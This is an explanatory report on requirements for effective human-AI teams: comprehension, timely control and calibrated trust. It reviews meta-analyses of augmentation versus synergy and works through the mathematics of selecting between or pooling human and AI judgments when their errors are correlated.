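# Comprehension, timely control and calibrated trust as requirements for human-AI teams

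## The claim that combining people and AI is not enough

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other's work to do a task. For example, a doctor might read X-rays with the help of an image classifier, or a programmer might give a job to an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) and then check the result. People usually form these teams because they expect the combination to do better than the people or the AI would alone.

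In 2022 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on scientific questions, argued that this expectation is wrong as it stands. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the committee wrote that teams of people and AI will not beat people or AI working alone unless the people can do four things:

- understand and predict what the AI system will do
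- develop appropriate trust in it
- make accurate decisions based on its input
- exert control over it in a timely and appropriate manner

The committee presented this as its own judgment, based on a review of research on teams and automation rather than an experiment. It was thinking mainly of military operations, where people may have to make life-and-death decisions quickly and with poor information. It also conceded that nobody had yet measured how much each characteristic of a team matters, so its list has no weights or thresholds.

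Making accurate decisions differs from the other requirements because it is almost part of the definition of a successful team. If a doctor looks at the classifier's output and still reaches the wrong diagnosis, the team has failed at its purpose. Understanding, trust and control are means to accurate decisions. A team could have all three and still fail, or lack them and succeed by luck, so their effect on success has to be investigated.

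This report examines three further conditions. Comprehension is the ability to predict what the AI will do, and where it will fail, well enough to act on that prediction. Timely control is the ability to change or stop what the AI does in time to prevent harm. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the AI is, both overall and from case to case.

### Better than whom?

The committee's sentence compares the team with two rivals, the person alone and the AI alone. Many studies only make the first comparison, and it's easy to read more into them than they support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use separate names for the two possible results. Write P for the person's score alone, A for the AI's score alone and T for the team's score:

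- Human augmentation means that T is greater than P.
- Human-AI synergy means that T is greater than both P and A.

In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI's prediction and, in some cases, a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of review. People alone got 55% right, the AI alone got 73%, and people with the AI got 69%. The AI therefore augmented people's accuracy substantially, by 14 percentage points, but there was no synergy, because the team scored 4 points below the AI alone. If only accuracy mattered, it would have been better to let the AI do the job by itself.

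The same researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of birds, keeping the same design, interface and pool of participants. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, a synergy of 9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to overrule the AI if they are good at the task, but not if they are bad at it. The scores alone don't establish this hypothesis, but if it's right, a team's success depends on whether the person can tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which is the sort of ability the committee had in mind.

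Augmentation is still worth measuring where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the AI cannot be used alone and the right baseline is the person alone. But the committee's claim is about synergy, so a study showing that AI improves people's performance does not count against it, however large the improvement. On average, experiments also find augmentation without synergy, and *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the same for generative AI.

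### Where the conditions come from

The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues had similar ideas before the committee did. In 2004 they drew on how people work together to set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They argued that joint activity rests on an agreement, often unspoken, to work towards a shared goal. They also argued that members have to be able to predict each other, redirect each other when circumstances change, and maintain shared knowledge and assumptions.

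The ten challenges carry this over to machines. A machine that is going to be a team player has to:

1. enter into the agreement, and signal when it can no longer do its part
2. model what the other members intend and how they are getting on
3. be predictable
4. be directable, so that people can adjust its behaviour as they go
5. make its own status and intentions obvious
6. pick up the signals that others give about theirs
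7. negotiate over goals
8. treat plans as open to revision with the other members
9. help direct attention to what matters, without flooding people with messages
10. keep down the time and effort that all this coordination costs

When ice on an aircraft's wings makes the lift uneven, the automation can compensate without the crew noticing. Everything seems fine until the automation gets close to the limit of what it can correct. The crew may then have to take over an aircraft in trouble, late and unprepared. They had the authority to step in all along, but they didn't know they needed to when it would have been easy. Comprehension and timely control are hard to separate in a case like this, because a control is of little use to a crew that doesn't know to use it.

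Klein and colleagues also pointed out that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable, and people may then be reluctant to adapt their own way of working to it.

Another source is the debate about autonomous weapons, particularly the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2019 Boardman and Butcher, writing for a NATO working group, described this as the ability to make timely, informed choices that influence an AI system and lead to the best possible outcome. According to the National Academies committee's summary of their conclusions, the person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it and change its behaviour, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment.

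These are five of the six conditions in the original work, Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The sixth is a sufficient understanding of the system itself: its state, the source and quality of its information, and the reasons for its recommendations. The committee mentions understanding the system just before its summary but leaves it off the numbered list. It should be listed separately, because a pilot can know exactly where the aircraft is and still not know what information the autopilot is using.

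Boardman and McNeish also point out that each condition is a matter of degree. A person might have two minutes to decide or two seconds, and might be able to choose from every possible course of action or only from the two on the screen. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have started to use the term "nominal human control" for cases near the bottom of these scales. A person is present, perhaps because a policy requires it, but has too little time, understanding or ability to act to make a difference. They may end up as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they could not really influence, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

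People can also control a system without supervising it live, by limiting in advance where it operates, for how long and what it may do. Sometimes this is the only option, because an adversary has cut communications, a system that defends against incoming fire has to react faster than any person could, or there are more systems than people to watch them.

Neither the ten challenges nor the NATO conditions list trust as a separate item, though Klein and colleagues noticed that people readily hand tasks to simple, transparent mechanisms and hesitate with complex ones. The committee added trust to its list, which makes sense because a person who has stopped checking can let an error through even if they understand the system fairly well and have plenty of time and a working off switch.

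### Tool or teammate

Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether they are building tools or teammates. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces this disagreement to the differing visions of two computing pioneers, J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart. Ben Shneiderman firmly favors tools and criticizes the talk of teams and team players in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book *Human-Centered AI*.

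Shneiderman's first reason is responsibility, since only people can be liable or accountable. Neil Armstrong landed the Lunar Module with a good deal of automation, but he was in charge and the module was not a partner. Another reason is that the metaphor leads designers to imitate people instead of using what computers are good at. One team had a rescue robot describe its video images to the operators in text messages, although the video itself would have given them more detail, faster. Shneiderman also argues that people are the creative force in science and art. That argument depends on what computers could do at the time, so it has aged less well than the one about responsibility, which would hold however capable computers became.

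Shneiderman also quotes the researchers Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who held that calling robots teammates encourages people to treat them as human teammates, which inevitably disappoints them. Shneiderman prefers the terms "supertools" and "tele-bots" for devices that may be highly automated but that a person controls. One example is the da Vinci surgical robot, which lets a surgeon make precise movements inside small body cavities. Its manufacturer is careful to state that the surgeon performs the surgery.

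The National Academies committee replied directly to Shneiderman, granting that the arguments have merit and that AI systems at the time fell well short of what an effective teammate needs. But it saw no reason why a teammate has to be human, since soldiers have long worked with birds and other animals. Nobody expects a search dog to search a collapsed building the way a person would. On the committee's account, a group is a team when its members have their own roles and depend on each other, so a rifle, helmet or map is not a teammate, even if a soldier relies heavily on it.

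The National Academies committee also denied that the word "teammate" implies what its critics fear. It said a teammate need not be humanlike, have equal standing or be free of human control, since being on a team is separate from commanding it. It advised against giving AI systems human features because this misleads people. In its view, the team idea lets designers draw on more than three decades of research on teamwork, and members of a team could back each other up and adapt when demands change. The committee added that assigning each member the tasks it does best is not enough to make a good team, because the ways members depend on each other also matter. It pointed to Coactive Design, a method that puts those dependencies first.

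So the two sides are closer than they sound. Both want a person in charge, and neither wants machines that pretend to be people. They are left mostly with the factual question of whether the word "teammate" leads users to expect abilities that the AI does not have. If it does, that would damage both comprehension and trust. The National Academies committee suggested a measure that could help answer this question, the over-promise rate, which is the share of relevant task situations in which the AI falls short of what people expected. An analog watch does very little, but it has a low over-promise rate because nobody expects it to do more than tell the time.

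Researchers still disagree about what makes an AI a teammate rather than a tool. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) finds that experimenters interpret the definition of human-AI teaming differently, and that it is often unclear what makes the AI in their studies more than a tool. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) cites a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teaming. Nearly half of the reviewed work used what the reviewers call an "assistant" set-up, in which one person and one AI take turns and the person always goes first.

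Results from a set-up where the AI waits for the user may not carry over to an AI agent that works through a long task on its own. This limit matters more than whether "team" is the right word. The three conditions don't depend on the team metaphor, since a surgeon needs to anticipate, control and suitably trust a robot whatever it is called.

### Necessary for what?

When the committee wrote "unless", it claimed that its conditions are necessary, meaning that the result does not happen without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. Water and oxygen are not sufficient for human life, even together, because both can exist where there are no people.

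A counterexample to the claim would be a team that lacks one of the three conditions and still reliably does better than either the person or the AI alone. The committee never promised that the conditions would be enough, so a team that meets all three and does worse than the AI alone is not a counterexample. The conditions also come in degrees. Almost every user understands an AI system a little, and no user understands it completely, so "comprehension is necessary" means very little until someone specifies how much comprehension, of what, and for which task.

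The claim also means little until someone specifies the goal of combining people and AI. In its sentence, the committee gives only one goal, which is to get better results than either could alone. But people have at least two other reasons for pairing a person with an AI.

One of them is safety, which average performance may not reflect. Suppose a person overrules an AI too often, lowering the average score, but catches the one error in a thousand that would have killed someone. That team has no synergy on the usual measure but may still be the safer choice. NATO broadened its description of human control in this direction. The 2019 version referred to reaching the best possible outcomes, while the later version that Boardman and McNeish report also covers preventing undesired effects, immediate or future.

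The remaining goal is to have someone who can answer for what happens. For this goal, it matters whether the person had a real choice, even when a different choice would not have improved the result. Boardman and McNeish conclude that people with only nominal control, who have little or no say in what a system does, cannot be responsible for it.

A condition could be necessary for one of these goals and not for another. In the hotel review task, the most accurate arrangement was the AI working alone, at 73% compared with 69% for the team. But suppose a website deletes reviews that the AI labels fake, and a hotel owner complains that some of them were genuine. Someone at the company then has to be able to find out what happened and restore those reviews, and the AI's 4-point advantage in accuracy doesn't help with that.

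## What experiments find when people and AI work together

The hotel review and bird photograph tasks gave opposite results under the same design, so no single experiment can show whether people and AI usually do better together. Researchers have therefore pooled the results of hundreds of experiments. Pooling requires a common scale, because one experiment might measure the number of correct diagnoses and another a programmer's speed or an essay's grade.

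The scale they use is Hedges' g. They take the team's average score, subtract the average score of whatever they are comparing it with, and divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary:

g ≈ (team average − comparison average) ÷ standard deviation

If people average 70 points on a test alone and 75 with an AI, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means the team did worse than people alone. The full formula also corrects slightly for experiments with few participants.

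Augmentation compares the human-AI team with the person alone, and synergy compares it with the better of the person and the AI. Neither effect size converts directly into percentage points, because g also depends on how spread out the scores are. A 5-point gain that gives a g of 0.5 would give only 0.25 if the scores were twice as spread out.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

For their 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 74 suitable papers describing 106 experiments. Many experiments had several conditions or performance measures, so together they gave 370 effect sizes, or values of g.

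Average augmentation was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.53 to 0.74. Average synergy was -0.23, with an interval of -0.39 to -0.07. So people did much better with AI than without it, but on average the team did worse than its better member would have done alone. Teams also beat their weaker member by a wide margin (g = 1.14), so the typical team's performance fell between those of its two members.

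The results behind these averages vary widely. Of the 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive for synergy. Synergy is therefore not rare, and it is useful to ask when it happens.

Synergy depended largely on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. It averaged 0.46 when people outperformed the AI and -0.54 when the AI was better. The AI was better in 249 of the 370 cases, so the overall average partly reflects which tasks researchers chose to study, and a collection with more tasks that people were good at might well have shown synergy on average. Augmentation, by contrast, was larger when the AI was stronger (0.74) than when the person was (0.40). The experiments where AI helped people most thus tended to be the ones where the AI would have done better alone.

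Synergy also varied with the kind of task, averaging -0.27 when participants chose between options or gave a number, and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, though, and the true average for those tasks could easily be zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

Almost all of these experiments had the person and the AI each tackle the whole problem, with the person making the final choice. Only three divided the work in advance:

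- Physical therapists corrected an AI's analysis of a patient before the AI made its assessment. The combination was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists and 87% for the AI.
- An AI classified the images it expected to judge better than a person would, and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- An AI drafted summaries for people to edit. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, which was worse than the 5.8 that people got by writing their own.

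Three experiments are too few to support a general conclusion, but in both successes the person did the part of the job where a person had something to add.

There are two reasons to treat the averages with care. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the results for augmentation, though not for synergy, so the true benefit to people may be smaller than 0.64. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also points out that most of the experiments predate today's large language models and often used simple classifiers, though it cites a study in which physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4 while the model alone far outscored them.

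### The same question for generative AI

In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues published an update that covers only generative AI. AI agents do most of the reviewing. They follow citations, screen what they find, read the promising papers and extract the numbers, and they repeat this on a schedule as new research appears. By October 26 they had gone through 15,495 records and included 420 papers.

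| | 2020–2023 experiments | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Synergy | -0.23 (370 effect sizes) | -0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

The results are similar even though the two collections hardly overlap. The synergy figure is lower for generative AI, but its confidence interval (-0.52 to -0.18) overlaps with the earlier one, so it would be wrong to conclude that the shortfall has grown.

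Teams did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which fits the therapist and image examples. Augmentation was also greater in experiments that provided explanations. But these analyses were exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using easier tasks or more experienced participants.

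The update's main weakness is that it has few experiments on synergy. Fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes come with a score for the AI alone, and these come from 54 experiments that may not be typical of the rest. Removing eight outlying experiments shrank the shortfall from -0.35 to -0.20. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so the models in these experiments will generally be older than the ones people now use.

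It is unclear whether AI agents can be trusted to do a meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage by hand, and had an agent built on another company's model check 30 more. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are encouraging, but the researchers call their manual checks a sanity check, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

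### Whether people had a chance to learn

Participants in experiments usually don't find out when the AI was wrong, while people who work with an AI every day do at least sometimes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis and recorded what chances to learn each experiment gave participants. The typical participant came for a single session, had no practice and worked through about 30 cases without seeing the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers (outcome feedback), usually after every case.

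Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and -0.17 without it. Both estimates are compatible with zero, and Berger and colleagues put the probability that feedback went with higher synergy at 84%, which is suggestive at best. The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its output:

- With explanations but no feedback, synergy was -0.31, and clearly negative.
- With explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, though the interval ran from -0.18 to 0.48.

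Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be why explanations seemed useless in the 2024 synthesis, since averaging all the experiments mixes two opposite patterns. A plausible reason for these patterns is that an explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and a person who never sees the right answer can't find out which explanations to trust. With feedback, they can start to notice, for example, that the AI goes wrong when it bases its verdict on a review's length.

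This evidence is still thin. Only 24 results, from four studies, combine explanations with feedback. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback might have had higher synergy for some other reason. The effects kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues accounted for the other factors in the original synthesis one at a time. They also found, in three studies with case-by-case data, that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals.

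If feedback does help, it isn't obvious which experiments are realistic, because jobs differ in how much feedback they give. A warehouse manager finds out within days whether a forecast was right, while a recruiter never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Berger and colleagues accept that late, noisy or misleading feedback can hinder learning, so the low averages may be a fair guide to some jobs and too pessimistic for others.

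### Whether there was a right answer to find

A more basic objection is that many participants could not have done well however hard they thought. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that an experiment can show flaws in people's decisions only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best choice from everything the researchers provided. Otherwise, the researchers have no standard for calling the participants' choices biased.

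Comparing each choice with what happened isn't enough to show whether people decided well. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast says rain is likely has decided well, even if the day turns out dry. Researchers also have to tell participants how they will score the answers, or people will pursue different goals and their results won't be comparable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), describes an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the AI predicts a delay, and that it is equally accurate for late and punctual flights. If half of all flights are late, the chance that this one will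 be late is 80%. If only 5% are late, most of the AI's warnings are false alarms, and the chance is about 17%:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a rational person should follow the warning when half of flights are late and ignore it when 5% are. Participants who don't know the rate have to guess it, and researchers might then report a reasonable guess as overreliance on AI.

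Hullman and colleagues applied their test to 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions. The test was relevant to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition.

Hullman and colleagues agree that a randomized experiment can show that AI made people more or less accurate, but they object to concluding from this that people decided badly. An AI trained on thousands of past flights has in effect learned how often flights are late, and participants who have seen none are at a disadvantage that has little to do with their judgment. Telling participants the outcome of each case could make up for some of this, but they would learn only a little from each one, and 30 cases may not be enough.

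The averages show only that teams mostly did worse than the better of their members under the conditions that researchers set up. People might not do as badly with better information.

### A team that beat both of its members

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearer successes. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of a fashion product in games based on real sales data, deciding in each period how much to order. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid to store the excess if they ordered too much. Deliveries could be late, and in one of the three games some orders never arrived.

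Participants played up to three games, each under a different arrangement, with the combination of arrangements chosen at random. A conventional algorithm used past demand to recommend each order. The researchers also ran the algorithm without people, and had a large language model play with the algorithm's advice. They scored profit as a fraction of what a player would earn by meeting all demand without ever having stock left over, an ideal that no real player could expect to reach.

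| Who placed the orders | Help available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model | Algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person | Algorithm's and model's recommendations, with the model's reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model | Algorithm's recommendation, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

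People who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning, and then placed the order themselves, scored about 10% higher than the model alone or people working without it, whichever did better. Baek and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a comparison that looked good by chance.

However, an average like this can mislead. Suppose the model scores 50, half of the people score 40 alone, and the other half score 60. If the weaker people copy the model and the stronger ones ignore it, the teams average 55, which beats both the model's 50 and the people's average of 50. Yet no team has scored higher than its better member would have scored alone.

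Baek and colleagues could not check this person by person, because nobody played the same game both with and without the model, so they compared the distributions of scores in the two groups. If 80% of people would score below some level using the better of their own play and the model's, but only 40% of the teams do, then at least 40% must have gained from the collaboration. They estimated that the share of people who did better with the model than either would have done alone was at least 60% in one game, 36% in another and 30% in the third. These minimums are rough, since each arrangement had only about 20 players per game. The average gain per person was clearly above zero in only one of the three games.

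The order records give some idea of how people helped. People departed from the model's advice most after sudden jumps in demand. When deliveries went missing, the model sometimes kept counting them as stock on its way, and people ordered more to compensate. For a blazer, they ordered less than the model advised in summer and more as autumn approached. The model could also reason this way, and often did. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model had similar skills but made different mistakes, so each could catch some of the other's.

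However, the people working "alone" had the algorithm's recommendation, so nobody measured how well people would do without help. Unaided people would probably have scored lower, and if so, the team would still have won. The experiment also covered only three products, and a stronger model might leave people less to correct.

### Why the averages don't identify a cause

The winning arrangement in the inventory game partly met all three conditions. Players could read the model's reasoning, they had the final say over every order, and they saw the actual demand after each period, so they could learn how far to trust the advice. The National Academies committee would have predicted this result. But the researchers never tested the same arrangement without the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoning contributed. People who could guide the model only every four periods did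 no better than the model alone. Less timely control could explain why they did worse than the winning group, but so could having to write advice instead of entering a number.

The pooled results have the same problem on a larger scale. The 2024 synthesis records whether people saw an explanation, but not whether they could anticipate the AI's mistakes afterwards. An average score also doesn't show how people used the advice. In the hotel review task, the AI got 73 out of 100 right and the team got 69. Each review was either genuine or fake, so overruling the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. One participant could have reached 69 by overruling four right answers and no wrong ones, and another by overruling 20 right answers and 16 wrong ones. They need different help, because the first follows the AI almost everywhere and misses all of its errors, while the second catches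 most of its errors but overrules too many right answers.

This research has barely examined timely control. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 synthesis, the person made the final decision, so a lack of formal authority can't explain most of the losses. Berger and colleagues counted only 2 effect sizes out of 370 from systems that acted unless the person vetoed them, and none from people who were doing other tasks at the same time. An aircraft crew or someone supervising an AI agent is in a very different position from a participant who can look at one photograph for as long as they like.

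To find out whether one of the conditions matters, researchers have to change it and keep the others the same. For example, they could give two groups the same AI, controls and time, but teach only one group where the AI tends to make mistakes.

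## How much a combination of person and AI can gain

Suppose a person and an AI look at the same 1,000 X-rays and each answers yes or no to whether there is a fracture. Someone later compares their answers with the truth:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 700 | 100 |
| Person wrong | 150 | 50 |

Out of 1,000 cases, the AI alone gets 850 right and the person alone gets 800. Someone who always knew which one to believe would get 950 right, because at least one of them is right in that many cases. In the other 50, both give the same wrong answer, so choosing between them can't help.

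The two disagree in 250 cases, and with only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time. Suppose the team keeps every answer they agree on, and the person settles each disagreement correctly with probability q. The team's expected score is then:

T = 700 + 250q

This is higher than the AI's 850 only if q is greater than 0.6. Settling disagreements by tossing a coin would give 825, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The typical team in the pooled experiments also performed between the two.

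Always following the AI gives a q of exactly 0.6, so the person can go from 800 to 850 without knowing anything about when the AI fails. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies showing a benefit from AI advice used an AI that was better than people, so participants could have improved just by accepting all of its advice.

The team can score above 850 only if the person overrules the AI selectively. Say they overrule it in 60 of the 100 cases where they are right and the AI is wrong, and in 30 of the 150 where the AI is right and they are wrong. The team gains 60, loses 30 and scores 880. If they overruled the AI at the same rate in both groups, the team would lose more than it gained.

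Perfect selection can raise the better party's score by at most the number of cases that only the other party gets right, here 100. This limit tends to shrink as AI improves. Suppose the AI got 990 of 1,000 cases right, the person still got 800, and the person was right on five of the AI's ten errors. Perfect selection would add only 5, and the person would have to settle more than 97.5% of disagreements correctly to improve on the AI's score.

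### How large the opportunity is in practice

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) filled in this kind of table for 3,957 questions on topics such as unsafe plans, deception, bias and factual accuracy. They compared the most common answer from three human raters with the answer from Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. The people were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, and only the AI on 15.5%, so always choosing the right answer when either side had it would have scored 78.0%. To beat the AI, a method for choosing between the two answers only had to pick the right one in more than about 55% of the cases where exactly one side was right (15.5 ÷ 28.2).

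Shi and colleagues tried having a computer choose between the AI's answers and the human raters' answers, using signals such as how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, the selected answers scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone. This was even though the researchers used whichever selection rule did best on the test questions, which inflates the scores.

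When one party is well ahead, choosing between their answers has to be more accurate to improve on the better party alone. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of fine-tuned language models with a panel of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. The models were right on 56 and the experts' majority vote on 37. Only one side was right on 45 pitches, and on 32 of those it was the models, so a selector would have to choose correctly on more than 71% of the 45 to improve on the models. Perfect selection would have raised accuracy from 63% to 78%, but the paper calls this a retrospective bound, not a usable rule.

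In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) make the same point about complementarity in general. Researchers can measure it only after the fact, when they have the right answers, so a doctor can't use the measurement to decide whom to believe about a current patient. If the doctor already had the right answer, she wouldn't need the AI's prediction.

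A doctor could know how often the person and the AI are right on different types of cases. Suppose 100 of the 250 disputed X-rays show children, and the person is right on 70 of them, but on only 30 of the 150 that show adults. The totals are the same as before. Following the person on children and the AI on adults settles 190 disputes correctly, and the team scores 890. If the person had been right on 40% of disputes in both groups, knowing the patient's age would not have helped.

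*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites two general results by Donahue and colleagues. In a model that describes the person and the AI by their average error on each type of case, no combination can beat both if their error rates are the same for every type, or if one is never worse than the other on any type. A gain therefore requires some types on which the person is better, others on which the AI is better, and someone or something able to tell them apart.

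### Pooling two probabilities

Choosing a winner is not the only way to combine two opinions. Suppose a fracture is as likely as not before anyone looks. A doctor examines the patient and puts the chance at 60%, while an AI reads the X-ray and puts it at 80%. To pool these, turn each probability into odds, which are the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. The doctor's odds are 1.5 and the AI's are 4. If the evidence is independent, the odds multiply:

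1.5 × 4 = 6, and 6 ÷ (6 + 1) ≈ 86%

"Independent" here means that, among patients with a fracture, the doctor's findings give no clue to the AI's, and the same is true among patients without one. If the starting odds are not even, the product has to be divided by them, because both opinions already include the base rate, which should count only once. If 80% of such patients had fractures, the starting odds would be 4 and the pooled odds 1.5, or 60%. The AI's 80% would only repeat the base rate, so all the new information would come from the doctor.

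Many people would instead average the two opinions, which gives 70%. An average always falls between the two opinions, so it can't account for two separate pieces of evidence pointing the same way. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend multiplying rules partly because these rules let opinions reinforce each other. They call this "synergy", meaning a rise in confidence rather than a better score. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, discuss a proof that, for opinions about objective chances, a multiplying rule effectively adds the other party's evidence to one's own.

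Averaging also damages calibration. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often events happen, so that those given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. This is different from calibrated trust, which means trusting a forecaster to the right degree. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two doctors, one who sees only a patient's MRI scan and one who sees only the blood test. If both results are good, the patient is more likely to be healthy than either doctor would estimate alone, but the average of their estimates doesn't reflect this.

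Moving from 80% to 86% doesn't change a yes-or-no answer, because both mean yes. When the two parties disagree and the starting odds are even, multiplying their odds gives the answer of whichever is more confident. Combining their estimates matters more when acting requires a higher probability. If a hospital operates only when the chance is above 85%, neither the doctor's estimate nor the AI's would justify an operation alone, but the combined estimate would.

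### Why shared errors destroy the gain

The 86% figure is correct only if the doctor and the AI have independent evidence. If the same odd shadow on an X-ray misleads them both, multiplying their odds counts the shadow twice. If the AI has already used all the evidence behind the doctor's 60%, the best estimate is still the AI's 80%.

Shared errors also reduce the possible gain in the 1,000-case example. The table below keeps the AI at 850 and the person at 800 and changes only how much their errors overlap.

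| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Only the person right | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 30 | 120 | 970 |
| The example above | 50 | 100 | 950 |
| Person shares all the AI's errors | 150 | 0 | 850 |

In the bottom row, the person is right 80% of the time but can't improve on the AI's score. Independent errors, as in the top row, don't guarantee a gain either. There, the AI is right in 170 of the 290 disagreements, so someone who sees only the two answers does best by always siding with the AI, and scores 850, no better than the AI alone. To improve on that, they need more information, such as how confident each party is.

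Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured the overlap using photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, boats and ovens. They added visual noise at four levels to 1,200 photographs to make 4,800 images. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and ran five image classifiers on the same images. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs and estimated how closely the leanings towards each label were correlated within each pair.

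The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, but about 0.7 between two people and roughly the same between two classifiers. To see what this is worth, take two equally good sources whose correlation is ρ. In the model that Steyvers and colleagues used, combining them is like having one source whose signal stands out from the noise √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)) times as strongly:

| Correlation | Strength of the combined signal |
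|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.4 (person and classifier) | 1.20 |
| 0.7 (two people or two classifiers) | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

A person and a classifier gain about 20%, compared with 8% for two people or two classifiers. This is why adding a somewhat worse classifier could help a person more than adding another person. This held only within a fairly narrow band, where the person and the classifier performed at similar levels. With no correlation between them, the band would have been wider but still limited. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a mixed pair beats two people and two classifiers, which is different from testing whether it beats each of its members alone.

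Their classifiers are old now, but the pattern still seems to hold. In the 2026 experiments by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models share more errors when they are individually accurate and when they come from the same developer. Replacing the person with another AI may therefore raise average accuracy but provide fewer independent corrections.

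People and language models can share errors too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian reduced the correlations to 0.50 and -0.34, but most of the other prompts tested made little difference.

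Byun and Wilder also worked out why such correlations are a problem for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. If the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the person's, and its predictions are at least somewhat informative, the person can always give them some weight that is guaranteed to help. If the errors go in the same direction, that guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, and the person's own judgment noisy enough, to outweigh the overlap. The overlap is so harmful because of the person's uncertainty about the AI. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them.

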